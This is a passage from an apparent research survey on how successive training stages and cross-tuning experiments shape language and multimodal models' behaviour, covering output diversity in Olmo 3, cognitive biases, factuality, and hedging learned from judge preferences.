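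## Following one model through its training stages

Researchers need a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from the end of each training stage, because a matched pair can't separate the effects of instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Developers of fully open models publish these checkpoints along with the training data, so a researcher who finds a change between two checkpoints can look up what the model was trained on between them.

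Most of the studies below used OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, two fully open model families from the Allen Institute for AI. All their results come from text-only models.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

When asked the same question many times, a finished assistant tends to give answers that are more alike than a base model's. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the training stage where this happens. They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions of opinion. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times, and most tasks had 500 prompts.

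One of the 13 is the base model. The others belong to three branches that start from it:

- **Think** reasons at length before it answers. Its developers tuned it on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, then used DPO, then reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.
- **Instruct** answers directly. It went through the same three kinds of training, but its tuning examples came from more sources, including several GPT models.
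- **RL-Zero** is a set of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in four ways. One measure counts distinct words and short phrases, and another uses a classifier to judge whether answers contradict each other. Their main measure concerns meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the researchers compare the vectors in pairs:

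semantic variety = 1 − average similarity of all pairs of answers

Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, and the result is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing. The fourth measure uses the same similarities to estimate how many distinct meanings the 16 answers contain.

This table gives the change in semantic variety at each stage, in percentage points, with the base model's variety as 100:

| Branch | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
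|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

On the fourth measure, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 different answers, while the final Think and Instruct models' answers amounted to about 1.8.

Some of the drop in variety was harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions about format. Stories have no correct answer, but a judge model preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the tuned models' stories were much more alike. RL-Zero kept its variety but was much less accurate. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics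 problems, while Think solved 93%.

### The same methods with different data

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training in the same order but lost their variety at different points, so neither instruction tuning nor DPO removes a fixed amount of it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the data. Two related teacher models are likely to solve a problem in similar ways, and a model trained to imitate them learns a narrow range of answers.

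Another possible cause is that Think reasons before answering. The researchers tested this by giving it an empty reasoning section, so that it had to answer at once. They conclude that this never restored its variety, but their scores support this on only 12 of the 15 tasks. On summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's variety rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. It also rose on two sets of news summaries. The judge model rated one of the news sets much worse without the reasoning, so part of the extra variety may come from bad summaries.

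A bigger complication for the comparison is that Instruct's developers started from the Think model after its instruction tuning, not from the base model, and tuned it a second time. The −38 in the table is therefore the net effect of two rounds of tuning. Variety fell by 62 points in the first and recovered 24 in the second. DPO and reinforcement learning then removed another 28.

The same method first reduced variety and then increased it, which is one more reason to attribute the changes to the data. But the two rounds started from different models. Karouzos and colleagues point out that some of the recovery may come from retraining a model that had already lost variety, whatever the new data contained. We don't know how training the base model directly on Instruct's data would have affected its variety.

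The recovery was also uneven across tasks. The five tasks that involve general help, stories or opinions are the closest to describing a picture. On these, the average loss after instruction tuning, based on the published scores, was 57% for Think and 55% for Instruct, so the broader data made almost no difference. Most of the contrast between Think and Instruct comes from summaries, mathematics and short factual or reasoning questions.

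The two datasets also differ in more than the number of teachers. For instance, Instruct's examples leave out the reasoning and include requests to use software tools. To show that the number of teachers matters, someone would have to vary only that number. All 13 checkpoints are the same size. The developers trained each branch once, so it is hard to know how much the figures would vary in another run.

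### More words, fewer meanings

In the story task, semantic variety fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in Think, while the score for distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Someone who measured only vocabulary would have concluded that post-training made the stories far more varied.

Both can be true. A model asked several times to identify one dog in a photograph might write "a small black dog with a sleek coat, standing on the grass", then "a compact, dark-furred dog with glossy hair, positioned on the lawn". These descriptions share few words but pick out the same features. Another model might write "black dog", "dog on the left" and "dog by the fence", using a smaller vocabulary but identifying the dog in a different way each time.

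The base model's low score for words may also be due to the sampling temperature. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0 for it, and the lower setting may have made it repeat itself.

### Other habits change at other stages

DPO reduced Think's variety only slightly, but it can greatly change what a reply contains. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) is about advice that offers comfort in place of the help someone asked for. In one example, a person has just lost a job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A misdirected reply tells them to take time and lean on friends without telling them to file for unemployment benefits. To score a reply, raters ignore every purely supportive sentence and judge whether a useful answer is left.

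Ariel and Laban tested the base, instruction-tuned and DPO versions of an OLMo 2 model with about 7 billion parameters. In 65 scenarios that combined distress with a practical obstacle, 52.3% of the base model's replies were misdirected. This figure did not change after instruction tuning, but fell to 13.8% after DPO. Across all 130 scenarios with an obstacle, the misdirected share fell from 30.8% to 7.7%, almost entirely at DPO. The opposite failure, giving advice to someone who wants only comfort, declined mostly during instruction tuning.

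Ariel and Laban found a similar overall drop for Qwen 2.5, from 26.9% to 6.9%, but they couldn't tell which stage caused it because they had only a base and a final version.

The OLMo 2 figures come from two judge models, which agreed only moderately with outside human raters on this measure. Models with the same rate can also behave differently. A base model may fail because it continues the user's story, and an instruction-tuned model because it offers only sympathy. Ariel and Laban claim only that DPO is associated with the improvement in this one model family.

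Factual accuracy follows yet another course. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, asked three checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct for biographies of 500 people. They used language models to split the answers into separate claims and check each claim against Wikipedia. The last row of this table is calculated from their published totals:

| | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
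|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals to answer | 9 | 200 | 229 |
| Supported claims in the answers given (%) | 30.7 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Factuality score | 34.7 | 66.3 | 72.4 |
| Checkable claims per biography | 31 | 38 | 35 |

The factuality score nearly doubles at DPO, but it counts every refusal as a perfectly accurate answer. Without the refusals, the three scores would be roughly 34, 44 and 49. Even this gain may partly reflect which people the model refused to write about, since its answers about them would probably have been the least accurate.

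The last row is more relevant to long descriptions, because it suggests that DPO made the model put more into each answer. Refusals could also explain the increase, if the model declined to answer about lesser-known people and had more to say about the rest. But Becker and colleagues also asked about some 500 other subjects, such as companies and cultural topics. The model seldom refused these questions, and the number of claims per answer still rose from about 18 to 21 at DPO, then fell to 20. The number rose even though the developers had designed the preference data to encourage concise replies, according to *Olmo 3*. However, an answer with more claims is not necessarily longer, and Becker and colleagues did not set out to measure length.

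Some behaviours hardly change after pretraining. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined social stereotypes in more than 780 checkpoints, including some from every training stage of OLMo 2 models in three sizes. They compared the probabilities that models assigned to paired sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. It then stayed fairly stable through mid-training, instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, with small shifts for some kinds of stereotype.

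This is good evidence that post-training leaves some associations in place. But Yahia and colleagues measured which of two given sentences a model finds more likely, while Karouzos and colleagues measured what models write. A tuned model could keep the preference and still almost never write either sentence to a user. The researchers also tried a question-answering test, but early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer, even with five examples in the prompt.

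### A base model may already know how to answer

All these studies of post-training start from a base model that has already been through mid-training. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens of selected data, over a quarter of which resembled post-training data. By the developers' breakdown, about 6% of the total was instructions with responses, 14% was synthetic questions and answers, and 8% was examples of step-by-step reasoning. Language models, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, generated much of this material.

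The developers included instructions and reasoning in the training mixture partly to prepare the model for post-training. When they left both out of an earlier version of the mixture, the resulting base model did worse in every category of their tests.

They did remove the chat format's special markers. In a trial with the markers, the base model kept printing them in its answers, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 49% to zero because the scoring program could not read the answers. Without the markers, the released base model looks more like a model that only continues text, but it has still learned from conversations with assistants.

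Training of this kind can change behaviour a great deal. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, followed an internal 30-billion-parameter model from Tencent through five stages of pretraining. They showed each checkpoint the first few steps of another model's attempt to fix a software fault, then had it try to fix the fault by issuing commands. In the second stage, the developers added questions, answers and instructions to the training data. The share of turns in a format the software could read rose from 88.81% to 99.41%, and the share of valid commands from 79.78% to 97.06%.

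The model still fixed only about 10% of the faults, so it had mainly become better at keeping to the format, the kind of improvement researchers usually credit to instruction tuning. In the same stage, the developers also began reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. This often improves a model by itself, so the new data may not explain all of the improvement.

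In OLMo 2, mid-training sometimes matters more than post-training. *How2Everything* (2026) scored how well models write instructions for practical tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 10.4 at the end of ordinary pretraining, 22.3 after mid-training and 27.4 after post-training. A researcher who compared only the released base model with the final one would miss the larger gain, or credit it to web text. The average answer length hardly changed, at 90, 90 and 96 tokens. In the 1-billion-parameter version, post-training shortened answers from 83 tokens to 67.

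The same problem affects the results on variety. Karouzos and colleagues measure variety relative to the base model after mid-training, which they set at 100, so their table doesn't show any variety lost during mid-training. The earlier checkpoints are public, so someone could measure any such loss.

### Why the order of stages doesn't reveal the cause

The change that appears during a training stage also depends on what the earlier stages left, so it can't be attributed to that stage alone. DPO reduced variety by 4 points in Think and 23 in Instruct, but Think had only 38 points before DPO, while Instruct had 62. The reductions were therefore about 11% of Think's remaining variety and 37% of Instruct's. The reweighting formula predicts some difference of this kind, since a preference for one sort of reply has little effect on a model that already gives almost no other.

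When either of two influences could produce a behaviour alone, a researcher comparing checkpoints will credit only the one that came first. For example, if tuning examples and raters' preferences could each make a model's descriptions long, all the increase in length would appear during instruction tuning, or during helpfulness training if the developers had reversed the two stages.

A training stage can also have an effect that appears only in a later stage. Mid-training on instructions might not lengthen a base model's descriptions, but it could help the model learn to give long answers with less instruction tuning.

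Comparing more model families would help with some of this. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, used 21 checkpoints from seven model families: a base, an instruction-tuned and a further-trained version of each. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another text model whose developers released checkpoints from every major stage, along with the data mixtures. If a habit appeared at the same stage in all these families, a quirk of one developer's data would be an unlikely explanation. But instruction tuning comes before preference training in nearly all of them, so researchers still couldn't separate the effect of a stage from the effect of its place in the sequence. To do that, they have to train models themselves and change one stage at a time, as in the cross-tuning experiments on the first OLMo.

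### Multimodal models with public checkpoints

Researchers now have the same kind of access to at least one family of multimodal models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes models that process images and text and have a separate public checkpoint for each stage of post-training. The developers also released major intermediate checkpoints, the training code and all the datasets. The earlier Apertus models, one of which Nieth and colleagues tested, handled only text.

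Other releases cover part of the sequence. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) provides model versions from before and after visual instruction tuning, along with the data for both steps. A researcher could compare the two versions to study the effect of visual instruction tuning, but would first have to check whether the language backbone had already been tuned on text. *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) also lists several released checkpoints, from a pipeline with four stages of image-text pretraining and two of instruction tuning.

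Researchers could therefore show Ma and colleagues' photographs to one multimodal model at successive stages of training and see when its descriptions become long. The earliest checkpoints would probably need worked examples in the prompt, which bring difficulties of their own.

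## Crossing pretrained models with tuning data

Checkpoints show when a behaviour appears in one model's training, but not whether it would have appeared with a different pretrained model or different tuning data. Researchers can find out by cross-tuning, which means training each of several pretrained models on each of several tuning datasets. The behaviour follows pretraining if models with the same pretraining behave alike whatever the tuning data, and it follows tuning if models with the same tuning data behave alike whatever the pretraining.

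The strongest evidence that models' behaviour comes from pretraining is from an experiment of this kind, which tested how text-only models make decisions, not how they describe things. Other teams have run related experiments on multimodal models, but most measured only accuracy.

### Biases that appeared after tuning

The cross-tuning experiment followed up a result that seemed to favour tuning as the source of the behaviour. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) adapted classic experiments on human irrationality for language models. One tests the certainty effect, people's tendency to prefer a sure gain to a risky one that is worth more on average. The model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000 in the control version, and between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000 in the treatment version. Many people choose the $4,000 gamble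 in the first case and the certain $3,000 in the second, although $4,000 is 80% as likely as $3,000 in both.

Another experiment tests belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In both, the researchers scored the bias as

bias = share of treatment answers that pick the target − share of control answers that pick the target

The target is the answer that the bias should make more common. A score of 0 means no bias, 1 means the strongest possible bias in the human direction, and a negative score means a bias in the opposite direction. These are some of the results:

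| Model family | Certainty effect, base | Certainty effect, tuned | Belief bias on valid arguments, base | Belief bias on valid arguments, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The base models look almost unbiased, but a model that ignores the content of the question also scores near zero. In a third experiment, base GPT-3 almost always chose the last option, whatever the options were. The researchers also tested the two kinds of model differently. They compared the probabilities that base models gave to a fixed set of answers, but had the tuned models write their answers out.

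Worked examples in the prompt raised base Mistral's certainty score from 0.03 to 0.31, about what the tuned version scored without examples. The other base models stayed close to zero even with examples. *Instructed to Bias* leaves open whether the biases come from pretraining, tuning or both.

### Two pretrained models and two datasets

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to settle the question by tuning two pretrained models, OLMo with 7 billion parameters and Google's T5 with 11 billion, separately on each of two datasets. Tulu-2 consists mainly of conversations between users and assistants. Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks, each with a single instruction and answer. The researchers trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the starting values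 of the new weights.

They then tested the 12 models for 32 biases. In the anchoring test, the model plays a manager deciding what share of the testing equipment to give to a new protocol. In the treatment version, the prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. A biased model then chooses a larger share than it does without that question.

Each model's 32 scores form what the researchers call a bias vector:

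v = (v₁, v₂, …, v₃₂)

Two models with similar biases have vectors that lie close together. The researchers could therefore sort the models into two groups, either by pretrained model or by tuning data, and check which sorting put similar models together. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For a single model it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's average distance from the others in its own group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. A score near 1 means that the model is much closer to its own group than to the other, 0 means that it is equally close to both, and a negative score means that it is closer to the other group. The score for a grouping is the average over all models.

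| Grouping | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 |

The last column uses much longer vectors, with a separate score for each of 200 scenarios for 30 of the biases. The k-means algorithm looks for two compact groups without any information about how the models were trained. On these vectors, it divided the models by pretrained model, with two exceptions.

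Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that tuning makes only minor adjustments. They report the same pattern in models that others had made by tuning Llama 2 and Mistral on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT.

This replication has the advantage that the developers had trained all of the models' weights, but it includes only six models, three built on Mistral and three on Llama 2. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect division by pretrained model would occur by chance one time in ten. All three Mistral models came from one source and the Llama 2 models from two others, so a difference between tuning teams could be mistaken for a difference in pretraining.

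### How much follows pretraining

The models in the main experiment do form groups, but only weakly. On the shorter vectors, two models that shared a pretrained model were about 11% closer on average than two that didn't (a distance of 1.18 rather than 1.33). Sharing tuning data brought models about 4% closer.

Tuning data also mattered more than "minor adjustments" suggests. On the longer vectors, its silhouette score was half that of pretraining and statistically significant. Judging by the average scores that the researchers published for the four combinations, the pretrained model accounts for about 45% of the variation between them, the tuning data for 30% and the particular pairing of the two for 25%. Correcting for differences between seeds raises the pretrained model's share to about 55%, roughly twice that of the tuning data.

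These totals hide large differences between biases. The framing effect is a tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than equal gains, and the endowment effect means overvaluing things because one owns them.

| Bias (average of three seeds) | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
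| Belief bias on valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

The framing effect and belief bias follow the pretrained model. Loss aversion follows the tuning data just as clearly, since every model tuned on Tulu-2 scored higher than every model tuned on Flan. The endowment effect was strong only in OLMo tuned on Tulu-2, where it ran in the opposite direction from the human effect. So even within this one experiment, whether behaviour follows the pretrained model or the tuning data depends on the bias, and it's hard to predict whether the length of a description would behave like the framing effect or like loss aversion.

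Belief bias also shows why matched pairs and cross-tuning can seem to disagree. Before tuning, neither model had much of it, with scores of 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. Tuning on either dataset pushed OLMo well below zero and T5 above it. Comparing each base model with its tuned version would suggest that tuning caused the bias, while comparing the four combinations would suggest that pretraining did. These results are compatible because tuning brought the bias out and the choice of pretrained model determined its direction.

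Itzhak and colleagues describe this as a latent bias that the model acquires in pretraining and that tuning makes visible. Their experiment fits this account, but they inferred the latent bias from the tuned models' answers and did not measure it separately. Some other difference between OLMo and T5 could also make them respond to tuning in opposite ways.

The scores also varied between seeds. Status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in three runs of OLMo on Tulu-2 with different seeds. T5 on Flan showed almost no favouritism towards its own group in two runs (−0.04 and −0.08) but a great deal in the third (0.67). A study with one run per combination could easily have found the opposite sign for some biases. This is a problem for most of the multimodal studies below, because training even one multimodal model is expensive.

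### What else could explain the result

OLMo and T5 differ in much more than their pretraining text. T5 is larger and has separate parts for processing the prompt and generating the answer, while OLMo uses one network for both. The OLMo models were tuned for about 5,500 steps with 128 examples per step, and the T5 models for about 16,000 steps with 64, so T5 was tuned on about 45% more examples. Any of these differences could make models tuned from the same pretrained model resemble each other. The experiment therefore shows that some biases depend on the pretrained model, but it doesn't show that the pretraining data causes them.

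The researchers also tuned the models lightly. They trained only LoRA's small set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They checked that this lighter tuning recovered at least 85% of the original developers' improvement on the MMLU exam, but it reproduced the biases much less well. The original Flan-T5, with full tuning on the full dataset, scored 0.50 for belief bias and 0.86 for status quo bias, while the three lighter versions averaged 0.10 and 0.19. Across all the biases, the lighter versions' average scores correlated with the originals' at 0.59 for T5 and 0.49 for OLMo. The tuning data might have mattered more with heavier tuning.

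More basically, the result depends on which models and datasets the researchers chose to compare. They replaced one pretrained model with a very different one. Two versions of OLMo trained on slightly different web text would probably have produced a much smaller effect. The two tuning datasets differ in format, but they were not designed to teach different attitudes to risk.

Developers often choose tuning data for its style, as with *LIMA*'s long answers. If researchers tuned each of two pretrained models once on terse answers and once on long ones, the length of the replies would very likely follow the tuning data. They would learn more about pretraining by testing the models on requests unlike any in the tuning data, such as a request to identify one dog among three. If the length of the descriptions still depended on the pretrained model, that would be good evidence that pretraining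 affects length.

### Changing the backbone of a multimodal model

Researchers who build multimodal models usually run half of a cross-tuning experiment. They change the language backbone but keep the vision encoder, image data and training method fixed. This shows how much the finished model's behaviour depends on the backbone. It can separate the effects of pretraining from those of text-only post-training only if the backbones include both base and tuned versions of the same model.

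In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) used the LLaVA-1.5 method to train multimodal models from four language models: Vicuna, its base model Llama 2, and the base and tuned versions of Qwen2. They tested the multimodal models on multiple-choice questions, some about closely related kinds of flower, pet or food and others more general. Replacing Vicuna with base Qwen2 raised accuracy by about 7.5 percentage points on both kinds of question. Replacing it with tuned Qwen2 raised accuracy by almost the same amounts, 7.5 and 8.1 points. Replacing it with base Llama 2 made only a modest difference.

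In this experiment, a backbone's family mattered far more than whether its developers had tuned it. But the experiment tested knowledge, and all of the models had learned to answer in the required format. In Karamcheti and colleagues' comparison, Vicuna made models wordier than Llama 2 did, so two backbones can lead to similar accuracy but different prose.

Tuned backbones started ahead in Li and colleagues' experiments, but base ones gained more from additional image data. For individual pairs, the researchers also estimated when the base version would catch up. They described each version's accuracy as α + β ln D, where D is the amount of multimodal training data, and calculated where the two curves meet:

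ln D\* = (α_tuned − α_base) / (β_base − β_tuned)

The fraction is the tuned version's initial lead divided by how much faster the base version improves. The curves met at about 85 billion tokens for the smallest Llama 3.2 and 235 billion for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The median was about 141 billion, counting only pairs in which the base version improved faster. But the base version of one Qwen3 model was already ahead at the start, and the tuned version of the largest Falcon3 improved faster than its base version.

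Nobody has checked whether language follows the same pattern as accuracy. If it does, the backbone's earlier tuning would matter a great deal in LLaVA-1.5, which saw little image data, and much less in Qwen3-VL, which saw far more. The accuracy results give some reason for doubt, because the effect of extra data varied by task. According to the fitted figures, doubling the multimodal data for an average backbone adds about 1.8 percentage points on a set of tests that mostly involve documents and tables, but only about 0.5 on a set that includes instruction following and hallucination (claims about things that aren't in the picture). Extra image data may therefore change how a model answers less than it changes how well the model reads tables.

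Average accuracy can also hide changes in behaviour. In *Back to the Barn with LLAMAs*, Horawalavithana, Phillips and colleagues (2026) used the first three generations of Llama as backbones. Accuracy on questions about everyday scenes rose only from 61.8% with Llama 1 to 65.6% with Llama 3, but the Llama 3 model tended to fail on questions that the older two got right and to succeed on those they got wrong. Its results correlated with theirs at −0.27 and −0.21, while the two older models' results correlated with each other at 0.91.

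### When the backbone affects the wording

Horawalavithana's team also had the models describe geological images, which gives some evidence about language. They scored the descriptions mainly by how much the wording overlapped with reference texts. The three models scored 78.5%, 74.0% and 77.8%, with no trend from older to newer backbones, and all three did well or badly on nearly the same images. The backbone therefore made little difference once the models had all trained on the same descriptions.

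The exception was a request for latitude and longitude. The Llama 1 and Llama 2 models answered with city and state names and scored zero, while the Llama 3 model gave coordinates and scored 76.5%. All had trained on the same examples, so something about the backbones determined the form of the answer. Horawalavithana and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including Llama 3's larger pretraining corpus, larger vocabulary and better instruction following. The first two belong to pretraining and the third is largely a product of post-training, so we can't tell from this which stage was responsible.

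Ambiguous pictures offer another way to look for the backbone's influence. Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, used 29 pictures that people can see in two ways, such as the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. For most of the analysis, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to two labels, like "a vase" and "two faces". Their 12 models included three versions of BLIP-2 that had learned from the same image-text data but had different backbones. Two used versions of OPT, a base model, and one used Flan-T5, which is instruction-tuned. This table shows how closely the preferences of some pairs of models agreed:

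| Pair | Backbone | Image-text data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (Flan-T5) and InstructBLIP (Flan-T5) | same | partly the same | 0.96 |
| BLIP-2 (Flan-T5) and BLIP-2 (smaller OPT) | different | same | 0.52 |
| BLIP-2 (Flan-T5) and BLIP-2 (larger OPT) | different | same | 0.41 |
| BLIP-2 (smaller OPT) and LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | different | different | 0.91 |

The first three rows suggest that preferences follow the backbone, which is how Panagopoulou and colleagues interpret their results. But the two models in the last row agreed almost as well, although they shared neither the backbone nor the data. Flan-T5 may be an outlier, and it differs from OPT in architecture, pretraining and tuning. The preferences also depended on the exact labels. For a picture that can be seen as either a grimacing face or a beggar, the models' average probability for the face rose from 26% to 94% when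 the researchers replaced the labels with synonyms such as "panhandler".

The researchers also had the models describe the pictures freely, and the form of the answers seems to depend on the visual training. For one picture, BLIP-2 with Flan-T5 wrote "a woman's face". InstructBLIP, which has the same backbone but also had visual instruction tuning, wrote "The image features a silhouette of a woman's face in black and white." In the four examples that the paper discusses most fully, InstructBLIP averaged about 12 words and BLIP-2 with Flan-T5 about 5. BLIP-2's descriptions were about as short with the smaller OPT. Four examples can't establish much, especially as the team partly adapted the prompts to each model. But they suggest that the backbone can influence what a model recognises in a picture, and that visual instruction tuning influences how much it writes about it.

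*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) comes closest to full cross-tuning with multimodal models. The researchers tuned each of three base language models in two ways on the same 29,000 examples. One version was tuned in the ordinary way, to answer requests directly. The other was given relevant background text before the answer and trained to produce only the answer, so that it would rely on the supplied context instead of knowledge stored in its weights. The researchers then trained all six models with images in the same way, using LLaVA's method and data.

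The researchers had GPT-4 rate the models' answers about a set of varied pictures, using a scoring guide that penalized hallucination. In a second test, they measured what share of the objects mentioned in a description weren't in the picture.

| Pretrained model | GPT-4 rating, ordinary tuning | GPT-4 rating, tuning with context | Objects not in picture (%), ordinary tuning | Objects not in picture (%), tuning with context |
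|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.4 | 70.9 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7 | 74.2 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.1 | 78.5 | 8.5 | 7.2 |

When the models described images, changing the text-only tuning changed the GPT-4 rating by about 18 points for every pretrained model, while changing the pretrained model changed it by at most 8. Itzhak and colleagues found the reverse for biases. On the second test, tuning and pretraining had more similar effects. Tuning with context helped most late in a description, where models tend to make more mistakes.

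The 18-point difference partly reflects the scoring guide, since it fell to about 9 points with the usual guide. The two tuning methods were also designed to differ in how much they lead a model to hallucinate, whereas nobody chose the three pretrained models for that tendency. The measures cover the accuracy of a description, not its length or grammar. Still, the experiment shows that habits from text-only tuning can survive later training on images, so a pattern that a multimodal model brings from its backbone may have started in the backbone's post-training.

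### Changing the pretraining corpus

All of these experiments start from models that others pretrained, so they can't show which part of pretraining matters. To find that out, researchers have to pretrain the same model on different text and then tune every version the same way. Itzhak and colleagues rejected this as too expensive.

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model trained only on text acquires abilities that later help it with images. Their standard model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 30 billion tokens. Using Meta's computing resources, they trained 16 versions, each on a single kind of text, such as law, literature, food or computer code, and many more on controlled mixtures. They then gave every version the same image training, on about 1 million captions followed by 3.5 million instruction examples.

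Most of their results concern accuracy. Models were better at answering questions that require reasoning about an image if they had been pretrained on more reasoning text (code, mathematics and science), and accuracy rose until such text made up about 75% of the corpus. Text about how things look also helped, but a small amount was enough. The benefit of reasoning text held with three different vision encoders.

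Perception depended more on the later stages. When the researchers removed perception examples from the visual instruction data, performance fell most on reading text in images and answering general questions about images. Removing reasoning examples did less damage. Producing a good referring expression takes both abilities, since a speaker has to see an object's features and then work out which ones distinguish it from the other objects.

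In a more direct test of language, Han and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining corpus consisted of reasoning about code, then asked the models to explain in detail their answers to questions about images. The average explanation length was 8.31, apparently in words, when the corpus contained no reasoning about code, and 53.25 when it contained nothing else. They point out that the difference may partly reflect style, because texts about code often go through long sequences of steps.

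This is the most direct evidence so far that pretraining text can change how much a multimodal model writes. The models had the same architecture, image data and instruction examples, so only the pretraining text or chance could explain the difference. The researchers used a single random seed, which makes chance hard to rule out completely, but a sixfold increase is much larger than one would expect from chance.

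It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary models. No developer of a general assistant would pretrain it only on code, and 30 billion tokens is very little by current standards. The models also did the task poorly. A judge model rated only 4.5% of the explanations coherent when the corpus contained no code and 9.5% when it contained only code, so most of the long explanations were incoherent. Because the prompt asked for detail, the shortest answers may reflect a failure to follow the request more than a preference for brevity. The result also does not show whether the same models would write longer descriptions of a dog when the listener needed only two words.

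Such experiments are rare mainly because they take so much computation. Han's team also trained two larger 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. Each model took 128 processors about 32 days, or roughly 98,000 processor-hours, and the whole study took 500,000 processor-hours. By contrast, Itzhak and colleagues tuned OLMo in about 480 hours on slower processors.

The study doesn't show how the effect of the corpus depends on later training, because the experiment on explanations used only one set of instruction examples. A set full of short answers might have removed the difference between 8 and 53 words, or it might have left most of that difference whenever a request called for detail. To find out, researchers would have to cross several corpora with several tuning datasets, and ideally with different kinds of helpfulness training.

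## Changing the tuning data and watching the language change

Pretraining the same model on several corpora is expensive, so most researchers who run experiments to find causes vary the tuning data instead. They tune copies of one pretrained model, changing only the data, so pretraining can't explain any differences in the copies' language. These experiments are the strongest evidence against the assumption that a tuned model's language comes from pretraining.

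### From a judge's taste to a model's habit

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) traced hedging from the models that judge answers to the preference data their judgments produce, and then to a multimodal model trained on such data. They started with 96 answers that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 had given to questions about images. Using fixed rules, they hedged plain statements, added a stock phrase like "Based on the visual information in the image" at the start and put an uninformative sentence at the end. The answer "No one is sitting on the bench. It is empty." became one in which no one "appears to be sitting on the bench" and the image "captures this moment with clarity".

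Three judge models scored both versions. The average score from Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 2.38 to 2.58, and the averages from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 rose by 0.17 each, all increases of about 8%. The judges also flagged fewer of the new answers as describing things that weren't in the picture, but the difference was only one to three answers out of 96.

The rules changed three things at once, so the judges may have liked the stock phrases or the extra length more than the hedges. Part of the higher score may also be fair, because the judges found hallucinations in more than half of the original answers, and saying there "appears to be" a frisbee when there is none is arguably a smaller mistake than saying there is one.

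Liang and colleagues then looked for the same preference for hedging in VLFeedback, a public collection in which GPT-4V rated answers from 12 multimodal models. They compared only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 15%. The preferred answers contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48. They also trained LLaVA-1.5 with DPO on pairs labeled with these ratings. Across three sets of image questions, the number of hedges in its answers rose from 1,874 to 4,263, a factor of 2.3, and "seems to be" became 4.1 times as common.

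| Expression | Preferred answers, relative to rejected ones | LLaVA before DPO | LLaVA after DPO | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "appears to be" | 1.85× | 798 | 1,681 | 2.1× |
| "suggests" | 1.71× | 118 | 364 | 3.1× |
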